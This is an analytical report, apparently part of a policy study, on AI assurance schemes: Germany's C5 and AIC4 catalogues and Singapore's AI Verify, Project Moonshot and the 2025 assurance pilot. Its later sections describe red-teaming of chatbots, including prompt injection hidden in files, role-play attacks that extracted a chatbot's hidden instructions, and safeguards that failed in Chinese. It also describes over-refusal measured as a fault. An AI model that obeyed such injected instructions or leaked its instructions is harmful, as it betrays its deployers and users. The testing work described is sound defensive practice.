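C5 has been used far more widely than AIC4. AWS's C5 report covered 141 services in 2021. AWS's *2024 C5 Type 2 attestation report available with 179 services in scope* gives the figure for three years later, and Jioshvili's *AWS achieves 2025 C5 Type 2 attestation report with 183 services* gives the latest. These figures show how widely one company applies C5, not how many companies use it. No total published by BSI was found in the searches, but by 2020 BSI's president was already writing of many providers, large and small, German and foreign.

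The growth of C5 is often attributed to demand from customers and legal requirements. The dates suggest that customer demand came first. AWS has followed C5 since it began in 2016, and in 2020 BSI's president reported that many customers outside the public sector were asking for attestations. Banks and insurers, which are closely regulated, were using them as evidence. The German rule on health data in the cloud, which now requires a Type 2 attestation, came several years later, so it can explain why more providers have sought C5 recently but not its early growth.

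BSI's president had an interest in calling C5 a success, so his account needs support from other sources. Providers' advertising offers a little. ]init[ presents its attestation as proof of security for public authorities, and Arvato Systems aims its advertising at highly regulated industries. Both companies evidently expect buyers in those markets to care about attestation.

C5 may also have spread because it required little extra work. BSI based it partly on ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, and on a list of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Large providers had often been through similar audits and could presumably reuse much of the evidence. A company that already has C5 also saves work on AIC4, though less, because robustness tests and records of training data are new. Yet none of the large cloud companies appears to have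 announced an AIC4 audit, so saving work was not enough on its own to make a scheme spread.

Timing may also have hurt AIC4. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two months after BSI published the catalogue, and a company could sensibly wait to see what the law would require. Demand therefore can't be assumed to explain the whole difference between C5 and AIC4. But it fits the evidence best, because customers wanted C5 and a law later required it, while no known law requires AIC4.

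KPMG disagrees to some extent. It warns providers in sectors such as healthcare that they may be shut out of tenders or lose contracts without C5 or AIC4 "certification". But it gives no example of a tender that asked for AIC4, and since it mentions the two catalogues together, the pressure may come entirely from C5. KPMG also treats the matter as urgent because the AI Act was due to apply in full from August 2026, but the EU has since moved that date for high-risk systems.

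### Large language models

BSI wrote AIC4 for what it calls standard machine learning methods. Its examples are deep neural networks and two older techniques, random forests and boosting, which combine many simple models. Typical uses include classifying images and processing text or speech. Large language models fall within the definition because they are deep neural networks that process text.

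The fit is poorer in practice. BSI excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions, from the catalogue's explicit focus and says the criteria would need adapting for it. Developers of language models now rely heavily on this technique to make models follow instructions and reason. Many chatbot providers also rent their language model from another company, so they can hardly trace its training data, which they have never seen. Performance is also harder to define for a freely written answer, which can be accurate but unhelpful and rude, than for message sorting, where sending a message to the wrong team is plainly an error.

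The criteria on attacks have remained more useful because they are general enough to cover newer threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a chatbot will read. A provider that follows SR-02 today should list prompt injection as a threat. An auditor could fault a provider that left it out, but would have no common test for judging whether the defence was good enough.

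*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) compares the Cloud Security Alliance's 247 controls for AI, which include defences against prompt injection, with several other frameworks. AIC4 came closest, with no gap for 210 of the controls, a partial gap for 34 and a full gap for 3. For the AI Act, only 50 controls had no gap. Much of the overlap with AIC4 probably concerns ordinary cloud security, because the Alliance built its AI controls on the same cloud controls that BSI had drawn on for C5. Bregkou gives only totals, so it is unclear whether prompt injection is among the gaps.

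### BSI's later catalogues

BSI has made conflicting statements about revising AIC4. In one answer on its website, it promises to cover reinforcement learning when it revises the catalogue. In another, it says it has decided not to update the current version because international work on test criteria and methods is still changing quickly. No revised version had appeared by late 2026.

AIC4 is now used mainly as a reference for writing other criteria, which was one of BSI's aims. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes itself as a complement to AIC4 and similar texts. Meyer-Vitali's *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung* (2025) still listed AIC4 among the important sources for assessing AI.

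BSI also has catalogues for particular sectors. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025), a review by the security consultancy usd, describes one for AI in finance and another for generative AI in the federal administration. The second fills part of the gap that AIC4 leaves for language models. It is non-binding and guides authorities through risk analysis, documentation and regular reviews, from a system's development to its retirement.

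The finance catalogue is more technical. According to d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, it has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, each with suitable test methods and possible tools. iason (2025), a consultancy, notes that BSI also matched each criterion to articles of the AI Act. One of usd's experts praises the catalogue for combining audits with technical security tests, which suggests that an auditor could attack a bank's model directly instead of only checking the bank's own records.

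Another of usd's experts points out that neither catalogue fixes specific methods, thresholds or test procedures. This is compatible with d-fine's description, since BSI can suggest tests without requiring them. Two banks could therefore try different attacks on their fraud-detection models, set different limits and both meet the same criterion. A customer or supervisor would then be unable to tell which model better resists attacks. Meeting the criteria also does not establish compliance with the AI Act; BSI says only that it may contribute. The first such audits were under way in the financial sector by August 2025, according to usd, but no published results have been found.

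## Singapore: AI Verify and the self-testing of predictive models

AI Verify is a framework and software toolkit that companies use to test their own AI systems. Two Singaporean agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission, launched it in May 2022. A company that uses it gets a report but no certificate, and there is no general pass mark. *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, a leaflet for users from the AI Verify Foundation, describes this as "no pass or fail".

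Singapore's IMDA went further than Malta or Germany, where developers chose their own tests, by selecting particular tests and giving companies the software to run them. But an AI Verify report is still a self-assessment, because nobody outside the company has to run the tests or confirm the results.

Singapore had published voluntary guidance on AI since 2019, including a checklist for companies. *AI Verify*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives two reasons for this voluntary approach. The government did not want regulation to deter investment, and Singapore, as a small country, expected to follow international rules more than set them. The EU's plans for an AI law then made it likely that companies would have to prove how their systems behave.

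The launch announcement, the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), stated that AI Verify would validate developers' claims about their systems but would not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system was safe or unbiased. As in Malta, the scheme tested systems against their developers' own claims.

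### What companies document

The framework has process checks for all of its principles but technical tests for only three: explainability, robustness and fairness.

AI Verify launched with eight principles and now has eleven, having added security, data governance, and the effects on society and the environment. In *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI*, Yeong, Lee and Tan explained on behalf of the two agencies that the original list left out security and data governance because good tests for them already existed elsewhere.

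For each process check, the company answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable". One check is whether it has told the relevant people that its product uses AI. To answer "yes", it needs evidence, such as emails or a published notice. Some checks require a measurement. For example, a company that buys a model from a vendor should test the vendor's accuracy claim on its own data and record the result.

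The number of checks per principle gives a rough idea of the framework's priorities. The 2023 figures below come from the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), and the current ones from the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

| Principle | Technical test | Process checks, 2023 | Process checks, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No | 8 | 15 |
| Explainability | Yes | 1 | 1 |
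| Repeatability and reproducibility | No | 15 | 10 |
| Safety | No | 9 | 17 |
| Security | No | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | Yes | 7 | 10 |
| Fairness | Yes | 10 | 6 |
| Data governance | No | 4 | 4 |
| Accountability | No | 8 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | No | 8 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, society and environment | No | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 3 principles | 85 | 106 |

In 2023 the largest group of checks covered reproducibility, meaning whether a company could trace and repeat what its model had done. Safety, transparency, security and accountability now make up 60 of the 106 checks, and fairness has four fewer than it did in 2023. Most of the framework is about how a company manages AI, though a count can mislead because one check may involve much more work than another. Only 17 of the current checks belong to the three principles that also have a technical test.

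### How the technical tests work

A company tests its finished model by loading it into the toolkit with a set of test cases and the correct answers. The toolkit runs the model on the cases and examines the outputs. At first it worked only with supervised learning models, which learn from examples with known answers, such as past loans that customers did or did not repay. The toolkit runs on the company's own computers, so the company does not have to show its model or data to anyone.

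The explainability test ranks the model's inputs by how much they influence its predictions. It uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants an 80% chance of repaying on average, but gives one applicant only 62%. The model uses two inputs, income and existing debts. Given only this applicant's income, it would predict 74%, and given only the debts, 72%. If income is added first, it lowers the prediction by 6 points and debts lower it by another 12. If debts are added first, they lower it by 8 points and income lowers it by another 10. SHAP averages the two orders, so income accounts for 8 of the 18 points and debts for 10. The toolkit repeats this for all the test cases and ranks the inputs by the average size of their effect.

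The ranking can reveal a problem by showing what a model relies on. The *Fact Sheet* from CCS, Singapore's competition and consumer regulator, gives the example of a pricing model that depends heavily on customers' age and might be taking advantage of vulnerable people. But the ranking may not reveal discrimination through a substitute variable. If postcodes closely follow ethnicity, the ranking for a lender's model may show a strong effect for postcode and none for ethnicity.

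The toolkit tests robustness by comparing the model's accuracy on the original test cases with its accuracy on altered ones. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, a guide to the newer version of the software, the toolkit alters tables of data with a "boundary attack". This method starts with a record that the model gets wrong and moves it step by step towards a real one, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong. The resulting record closely resembles the real one. For images, the toolkit adds faults such as blur.

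A large drop in accuracy suggests that small errors or deliberate tampering could change the model's decisions. In lending, though, the drop is harder to interpret, because a record with a lower income may describe a different applicant who should get a different decision.

To test the fairness of models that sort cases into classes, the toolkit compares error rates between groups, such as men and women. The guide lists eight measures, which amount to four pairs because both measures in a pair give the same gap between groups. For example, a model that approves 90% of reliable borrowers refuses the other 10%, so comparing approval rates gives the same gap as comparing refusal rates. A company's choice among the four pairs can decide the result.

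### One loan model, two verdicts

In an invented example, a lender tests its model on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In Group A, 800 would repay a loan, compared with 500 in Group B, whose members have lower incomes on average.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | |
| Applicants the model approves | 800 | 400 | |
| Approved applicants who repay | 720 | 360 | |
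| Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Share of reliable borrowers approved | 90% | 72% | 18 points |
| Share of defaulters approved | 40% | 8% | 32 points |

If the lender selects the positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay, its AI Verify report will show no gap, because approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. If it selects the true positive rate, the share of reliable borrowers who are approved, the report will show a gap of 18 points, because 28% of reliable borrowers in Group B are refused, compared with 10% in Group A. Two of the toolkit's eight measures show no gap for this model, and the other six show gaps of between 17 and 32 points.

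The lender could lower the approval threshold for Group B until the model also approves 90% of that group's reliable borrowers, or 450 people. If it has to approve 600 applicants to reach them, only 75% of those approved will repay. This closes the 18-point gap in approval rates for reliable borrowers but creates a 15-point gap in repayment rates among approved applicants, where there was none before.

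This conflict follows from the definitions. If *p* is the share of a group that would repay, *TPR* the share of reliable borrowers approved, *FPR* the share of defaulters approved and *PPV* the share of approved applicants who repay, then

*FPR* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) ÷ *PPV*] × *TPR*.

For Group A, this gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 40%. If two groups have the same *PPV* but different values of *p*, they cannot also have the same *TPR* and the same *FPR*, unless the model approves no defaulters or approves nobody. A lender will therefore almost always look unfair on some measure if its groups of applicants repay at different rates.

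The toolkit cannot avoid the choice of a fairness measure, and IMDA had good reason not to impose one measure on every use. A regulator worried about reliable people being shut out of credit would look at the true positive rate, while one worried about people taking on debts they cannot repay might prefer the positive predictive value. The toolkit's "fairness tree" guides users to the measures that suit their case. This makes the choice more deliberate, but the company still chooses the measures and the groups to compare.

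The lender also has repayment records only for the people it lent to, so its test cases may not include people it refused who would have repaid.

### What a report looks like

The only complete AI Verify report found in web searches is the foundation's 71-page sample, which covers an imaginary company's credit-risk model. Its results are not evidence about any real product, but the sample shows what a reader would learn from a real report.

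The summary page lists all three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished. The model was right in 50% of the original cases, which is no better than chance if the two outcomes are equally common. Its accuracy fell to 26% on the altered cases. The report calls this drop large and suggests training the model on noisier data.

The explainability page lists eight inputs, including age, gender and race. It suggests telling stakeholders about these factors, or grouping them into broader, "non-sensitive" categories if the details would reveal confidential information. It does not warn that a lender may have no legitimate reason to use race.

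To test fairness, the imaginary company chose to compare men and women on two measures and found gaps of 0.6 to 4 percentage points. If the company considers the gaps negligible and acceptable, the report makes no further recommendation.

The company also answered all 85 process checks. It had evidence for 32, had not carried out 29 and considered 24 not applicable. A reader can see every "no" and the associated risk, which is more than the public learns from a typical notice of a German cloud audit. However, a busy customer might read only the summary page, which shows both halves as finished.

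The results also need to be considered together, because a model that approved every applicant would be useless to a lender even though it would have no gap in the true positive rate and no drop in accuracy on altered cases.

### What the first users found and changed

At launch, the ministry named ten participants that had "tested and/or provided feedback": AWS, DBS Bank, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines, Standard Chartered Bank, UCARE.AI, X0PA.AI, and NCS with the Land Transport Authority. It is unclear from this wording how many of them ran the tests.

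Singapore Airlines gives the most informative account, in the AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*. It tried AI Verify on Joey, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about personnel matters. Joey finds and ranks relevant documents with a language-processing model, which the technical tests did not cover, so the airline mostly had to rely on the framework and process checks. It still added checks on the principles at several stages of development, improved its "model card" (a short description of a model's purpose and limits) and introduced a visual aid showing how well the model could be explained. These changes improved the airline's process, but the account includes no measurement of whether Joey's answers got better.

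X0PA, which sells recruitment software, used AI Verify's technical tests on a model that predicts which candidates an employer will shortlist. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*, the company spent about two weeks learning the toolkit, then built a data pipeline to check for bias at any time. X0PA reports that the fairness measures showed where bias might occur and helped it choose the model's inputs. The company does not publish the measures it chose, the gaps it found or the inputs it dropped, so an employer cannot tell how large any bias was or whether it remains.

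IBM piloted AI Verify on credit risk. In the AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify*, the company called the framework a good start but wanted international help to develop the tests for robustness, explainability and fairness, because the science was still young. A model-validation analyst at the bank UBS, quoted in CDOTrends' *Singapore Doubles Down on Responsible AI*, was more positive, praising the toolkit for producing a technical report on bias, robustness and the influence of each input "at the click of a button". The two views are compatible, since a test can be easy to run before anyone knows how to interpret the result.

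X0PA AI has also overstated its self-assessment. It states on its website that the framework "validates that our AI systems meet rigorous standards", and in a company profile it describes itself as "AI VERIFY certified" and as the only recruitment platform with this certification. No such certification exists. Deutsche Telekom similarly credited BSI with an audit that PwC had carried out, but PwC was at least an outside auditor.

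### The foundation and the question of uptake

During the pilot, only registered participants could use the toolkit, so outsiders could not judge it properly, as a lawyer complained in Pinsent Masons' *Singapore launches world’s first AI testing framework and toolkit*. In June 2023 IMDA released the code as open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it with companies and researchers. The foundation's leading members now include AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. Many of the companies that help to improve the tests therefore also sell the kind of product being tested.

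No official figure for the number of systems tested has been found. The official sources do give several other numbers, none of which measures uptake:

- Ten participants had tested the pilot version or commented on it by May 2022.
- More than 50 companies had shown "interest" in the pilot by June 2023, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), a copy of the official announcement.
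- The foundation started with more than 50 general members, but joining it is not the same as testing a system.
- The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users*, a collection of company accounts, has seven entries. One of them is about contributing code, and another is about an outside test of a language-model application.

In November 2023 a member of parliament asked how the government would get companies that depend on AI to join the AI Verify Foundation. The written answer from the Ministry of Communications and Information, *MCI's Response to PQ on Encouraging Companies to Enrol* (2023), describes AI Verify as voluntary and names X0PA as an early adopter, but does not give the number of users.

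The government may not know how many companies have used the toolkit, because they can download it, run it privately and don't have to tell anyone. Actual use could be much wider than the handful of published accounts. But one of the main aims was to inform customers, which unpublished reports don't do.

### Can a company's own test inform anyone else?

Critics can fairly object that self-testing lets companies show only what suits them. A company supplies the test cases, selects the groups and fairness measures, chooses what goes into the report, and decides whether anyone else sees the result. The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* tells users to design the report first, and the toolkit then collects only the files and answers needed to produce it. The lender in the example could include only the positive predictive value.

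AI Verify's rules make it harder for a company to hide a missing test. Standard templates fix the tests and checks in advance, and the summary page of the sample report has a line for tests the user skipped. Only an unmodified report that follows the framework counts as an AI Verify report. However, a company could still try several sets of test cases and publish the most flattering result.

Good companies would publish reports to set themselves apart if customers expected a report and treated its absence as a bad sign. But so few reports are public that a company without one looks normal. Failing also has no consequences, because the scheme sets no pass mark and no one announces failures.

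Yeong and colleagues called voluntary self-assessment "a start" and hoped that experience from many companies would produce benchmarks for each industry. IMDA left thresholds out of the first version because the technology, its uses and the test methods were all changing quickly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it planned to add them later. *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a 2022 article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a next stage with independent testing firms, consultants, and certification bodies that would approve test reports and certify claims about models.

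IBM's comments support the first part of this argument. If an experienced developer thought the tests were immature, a national pass mark in 2022 would have been arbitrary. The worked example also supports it, because a maximum gap of, say, 5 points would mean little until someone had decided which gap to measure.

The argument is a weaker reason for having no outside tester. An independent firm could choose the test cases and measures, run the same toolkit on the company's own computers so that the model and data stayed there, and report numbers without a verdict. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the toolkit suits independent testing as well as self-assessment, so the lack of an outside check was a choice about policy and cost.

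Singapore has since built part of what it promised. The foundation now grants twelve-month accreditation to firms that test AI systems, and AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA announced the scheme that October. The accreditation covers the firms, not the systems they test. The promised benchmarks have not appeared for predictive models. The current framework consists of principles, outcomes, processes and evidence, with no thresholds, and no body that certifies AI Verify reports has been found.

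Other regulators have begun to reuse the software. CCS has built a toolkit on AI Verify that companies can use to check whether their AI might break competition or consumer law. CCS does not endorse companies that complete the assessment, but using the toolkit could reduce a company's fine if it later breaks the law. CCS mentions no minimum score, however, so a company that runs the tests and ignores the results could also receive a smaller fine.

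### The 2025 revision and ISO/IEC 42001

In April 2025 the foundation added Veritas, a set of tests for financial companies, to the toolkit. The latest revision of the framework, on 29 May 2025, extended it to generative AI. Under robustness, for example, a system must now keep working "without producing undesirable output" when it receives unexpected input. The older wording required only that a system keep functioning, so a chatbot that ran without faults but insulted customers would have met it.

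The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* still offers technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness only for traditional models, and its guide still refers to 85 criteria although the framework now has 106. A company with a chatbot can record its process checks in a separate online tool and get a summary report. To test the chatbot's answers, it needs other software, which the foundation also provides.

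The foundation has also mapped the framework to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and to American and G7 guidance. Each mapping matches the framework's requirements with similar ones in the other document. A bank that has recorded who is responsible for its loan model, for instance, should be able to reuse that record to prepare for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The chair of the committee responsible for the standard welcomed the mapping as a practical step towards common rules.

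AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap mostly in their process checks, because the ISO standard covers how an organisation manages AI and sets no limit on a model's error rate. A company that completes AI Verify must still pay for an outside audit to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

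## Singapore: testing generative AI applications with outside testers

The first AI Verify toolkit suits models that choose between fixed answers, such as those that predict whether a borrower will repay. Singapore built a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, for applications that write free text, such as chatbots. In 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, its non-profit subsidiary, ran a pilot in which outside firms tested 17 such applications. IMDA used the lessons in a guide called the Starter Kit, and the foundation now accredits testing firms. None of these steps leads to a certificate for the application.

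### Why free text needs different tests

Software can score a loan model by counting how often its predictions match what happened, but text is harder to score. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives the example of "The cat sleeps on the sofa" and "A feline snoozes on the couch." The two sentences mean the same thing, but if one were the expected answer, a program that checks for exact matches would mark the other wrong. Counting shared words can fail too. If a refund takes 15 days and a chatbot promises it in 5, the answer would still score well because nearly every word matches.

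Testers often have no single correct answer to compare an output with, since two good summaries of the same report can differ. An application may also answer the same question differently each time, or refuse a harmful request at first and comply after ten messages.

Most of these applications contain more than a large language model (LLM), the part that writes the text. Developers add instructions and filters, and many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a company's documents and gives the model the relevant passages. A good model can therefore give a wrong answer because the search found the wrong document. The setting also matters, because an invented detail that is a nuisance on a staff helpdesk could injure someone in a hospital. For both reasons, Singapore decided to test whole applications where they are used and left the underlying models to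 other programmes.

### Project Moonshot

IMDA released Moonshot as an open beta on 31 May 2024, according to *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. It supports two kinds of test, benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. In red teaming, a person or another AI system tries to make the application misbehave and adapts to its replies.

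The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows users how to test whether an application discloses sensitive data. The user connects the application, chooses how many prompts to send and supplies access to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judges the answers. Moonshot then converts the score to a grade from A to E. The grade is closer to a verdict than anything in the older toolkit, but it is still only a self-assessment if the developer runs the test alone.

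### How the pilot worked

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025, and testing ran from March to May. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed an application with 16 specialist testing firms. Some pairs found each other, and IMDA and the foundation matched the rest. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) counts ten industries, including banking, healthcare and software. Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were open to a limited group and one was still in testing. Twelve were for staff and five for customers or the public.

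Every application had to contain an LLM or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and be in use or intended for use. The tests had to be technical and cover the application, not only its model. An organisation other than the builder or deployer had to run the tests, which AI Verify had never required.

Deployers decided which risks mattered most to them. For 12 of the 17 applications, the foundation's report gives a specific concern.

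| Deployer | Tester | Application | What they were concerned about |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckMate | Advai | Scam and fact checker | Attackers making it approve fraudulent messages |
| Fourtitude | AIDX | Customer-service chatbot | Offence to religious, cultural or racial groups in Malaysia |
| Synapxe | AIDX | Public health chatbot | Content that could harm users' wellbeing |
| ultra mAInds | AIDX, Aiquris | Search in company documents | Unsafe content |
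| MIND Interview | Fairly AI (now Asenion) | Screening of job candidates | Unfair bias by sex and race |
| Changi Airport | Guardrails AI, PRISM Eval | Visitor chatbot | Unsafe content and needless refusals |
| NCS | Parasoft | Coding assistant | Poor or insecure code |
| Standard Chartered | PwC | Emails to wealthy clients | Invented facts, breaches of rules on investment advice |
| Unique | QuantPi | Investment research | Irrelevant search results |
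| Tookitaki | Resaro | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Wrong or missing facts |
| Changi General Hospital | Softserve | Summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or follow-up advice |
| A manufacturer | Vulcan | Staff chatbot | Leaks of confidential information |

The other five were a work assistant at the government agency HTX, a staff chatbot at the bank UOB, a European financial company's investment tool, a road-safety chatbot and a confidential application at the drug company MSD. Inaccuracy was the most common concern across the pilot, at 15 applications, followed by unsafe content and breaches of sector rules or company policy at nine each, bias at five and security at three.

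Many of the 17 pairs used more than one testing method. Ten simulated large numbers of realistic or unusual users, nine wrote test questions for their application, seven used red teaming and five used existing benchmarks. Existing benchmarks were of little use for measuring accuracy, because no public test contains questions about one company's internal documents. Thirteen pairs had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data.

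IMDA and the foundation wanted to learn how firms test applications, so they set no pass mark and issued no verdict. They did not ask to see the results and did not know which applications had done well. A company that took part can say that an outside firm tested its application, but participation was not certification.

### How much a few hundred prompts can reveal

Most pairs used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

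Tests of this size find common faults but usually miss rare ones. If an application fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts will reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 400 prompts, a tester has a 98% chance of catching a fault that affects one prompt in 100, but only a 4% chance of catching one that affects one in 10,000. A public chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would show the rarer fault about once a day.

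In a guest article in the foundation's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts would catch a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence, and IMDA repeats this figure in the Starter Kit. The figure is much too low. By the formula, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of catching such a failure, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. A company that followed the advice could wrongly conclude that it had almost ruled out a dangerous failure.

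### Checking an anti-money-laundering assistant

Tookitaki sells software that helps banks investigate suspicious transactions. Its assistant, FinMate, summarises each alert for an investigator, who could make the wrong decision if the summary includes a made-up payment or a wrong date.

According to IMDA's Starter Kit, Resaro tested FinMate on 400 samples, 200 in English and 100 in Mandarin. The other 100 contained realistic errors, such as missing values or numbers that did not add up, to test how FinMate handled poor records. Resaro based the test data on high-risk cases and used a partly automated process to prepare the correct facts for each sample. It then used an LLM to extract the facts from FinMate's summaries and compared them with the correct facts, focusing on names, dates, amounts and important instructions.

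The main measure was precision, the share of facts in the summary that are correct. Suppose an alert contains 12 important facts, and FinMate's summary states 10 of them, 9 correctly. Its precision is 90%, and its completeness, the share of the 12 facts that it reports correctly, is 75%. An investigator needs both figures, because a summary consisting of a single true sentence would have perfect precision.

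Neither figure reflects how serious a mistake is. Reporting a transfer of $9,000 as $90,000 counts the same as misspelling a street, unless the tester gives amounts more weight. The method also depends on the LLM that extracts the facts, because its errors could be mistaken for facts that FinMate made up. IMDA's account gives the size of the test but not FinMate's score, so a bank cannot use it to judge the product.

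### Attacking a public health chatbot

Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, runs a chatbot that answers the public's questions using material from the national HealthHub site. AIDX tested whether the chatbot would give unsafe advice or produce toxic or discriminatory content.

AIDX used about 500 benchmark cases on ethics, toxicity and fairness, and 700 adversarial prompts on less common dangers, such as unsafe self-medication. It also applied 14 attack methods, including misspelled medical terms, and had an AI agent press the chatbot harder over several messages. Its evaluators scored each answer on a five-point scale from full refusal, the safest result, to full compliance with an improper request.

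This scale works only for requests the chatbot ought to refuse. On such a scale, a health chatbot that refused every question would look perfectly safe even though it helped no one. Changi Airport's testers dealt with this problem by also measuring how many refused questions the chatbot should have answered.

The pair concluded that artificial prompts were not enough without realistic user behaviour, and that medical experts should help set the safety threshold. IMDA's account again omits the scores.

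### What the Starter Kit measures

IMDA published a draft of its voluntary Starter Kit for consultation in May 2025 and version 1.0 in January 2026, after comments from more than 60 companies. The draft covered four risks, and the final version added bias in decisions.

| Risk | What the tester measures | How the tester judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Share of statements that are correct or supported by the source; share of necessary facts included; whether the application declines questions outside its subject | Compares answers with expert answers or source documents, using fixed rules or another model |
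| Bias in decisions | Gaps in error or approval rates between groups; how often a decision changes when only a detail such as gender changes | Calculates the gaps; uses another model or a person to spot changes in the reasoning |
| Undesirable content | Share of answers that break the content rules; how many messages it takes to get one; share of harmless requests refused | Uses a ready-made content filter, another model or human reviewers |
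| Data leakage | Share of attempts that reveal sensitive data, for each type of data; share of harmless requests refused | Searches for patterns such as ID numbers; uses another model or a person for indirect leaks |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Share of attacks that succeed; how well the application does its normal job under attack | Uses pattern searches, classifiers, another model or human reviewers |

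An application can score well on one measure and still be poor. For example, a summary that copies its source word for word is fully accurate and complete, so IMDA suggests measuring length as well.

Asenion tested MIND Interview for bias by creating candidates who gave identical interview answers but differed in sex and race, then comparing the scores the tool gave them. It applied the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's success rate should be at least 80% of the reference group's rate. If 50 of 100 candidates in the reference group succeed and 30 of 100 in another group do, the ratio is 60% and the tool needs investigation. Because the answers were identical, the test isolates the effect of the stated sex or race, but it would not show whether the tool marks down real candidates for an accent or turn of phrase that is common in one group.

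Developers can test for leaks by planting invented "canary" phrases in the application's documents and then trying to extract them. In the pilot, Vulcan tried to get a manufacturer's chatbot to reveal product specifications and its own hidden instructions. Asking the chatbot to play a role was the most effective attack. Some safeguards that worked in English failed in Chinese, which is one of the few specific weaknesses that IMDA reports from the pilot.

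Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that people use on WhatsApp to check suspicious messages, with adversarial prompts that were either typed directly or hidden in a file, as in prompt injection. Advai took 300 samples from one public benchmark and 100 from another, then had people write 386 more, including subtle imitations of scams. The public samples gave a quick overview, but Advai needed its own prompts to find weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

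### Who sets the pass mark

IMDA rejects a universal pass mark, because a medical chatbot has to be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries. It tells each organisation to set its own threshold before testing. For content such as child sexual abuse material, there should be no failures on a benchmark. In other cases, an organisation can compare the application with human staff, similar products, its underlying model or an earlier version.

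Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, provides the clearest example of a numerical threshold. It has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of answers to be safe. A chatbot tested on all of them could pass with 80 unsafe answers, although any failure on a high-stakes subject would still require investigation.

After testing, organisations may lower a threshold if they document good reasons, such as a new safeguard elsewhere in the process. This is sensible, but a buyer told that an application "met its threshold" also needs to know what the threshold was and whether the organisation lowered it. BSI's catalogue for AI cloud services in Germany creates the same difficulty by letting providers set their own limits.

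### Using one model to grade another

A person can judge perhaps a few hundred answers carefully, but not 100,000. Testers therefore often use an "LLM as a judge". They give a second language model the question, the application's answer and a set of criteria, sometimes with a correct answer or examples, and ask it for a score. Testers used this method for 13 or 14 of the pilot's 17 applications (the foundation's table and text differ by one).

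A judge model can recognise that "a feline on a couch" and "a cat on a sofa" mean the same thing, and it doesn't tire. But it can favour longer answers, change its score from one run to the next or miss the same subtle insult as the application. Its score depends heavily on how the tester words the criteria, and nobody can fully check its reasoning. A partner at PwC warns in the foundation's report that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application, although PwC had not seen this in its own tests.

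Even a fairly accurate judge can reverse a result. Suppose an application gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are unsafe, so it just meets a threshold of 95%. The judge misses 10 of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 38 of the 950 safe ones. It is right about more than 95% of the answers, but because it reports 78 as unsafe, the application scores 92.2% and fails. A more lenient judge could pass an application that should fail.

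Testers can discover such errors only by comparing the judge's scores with those of people who know the subject. Partly for this reason, human reviewers helped evaluate 13 or 14 applications. Some checks, such as whether a date is right or an ID number has leaked, don't need a judge, and rules are cheaper and more predictable for these.

The AI Verify Foundation concluded that experts were needed well before scoring began. Experts have to decide which risks matter, choose the measures, label the test data, check the automated judge and interpret the results. For example, a standard measure of summary quality might weight every fact equally, but a doctor knows that a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps is useless.

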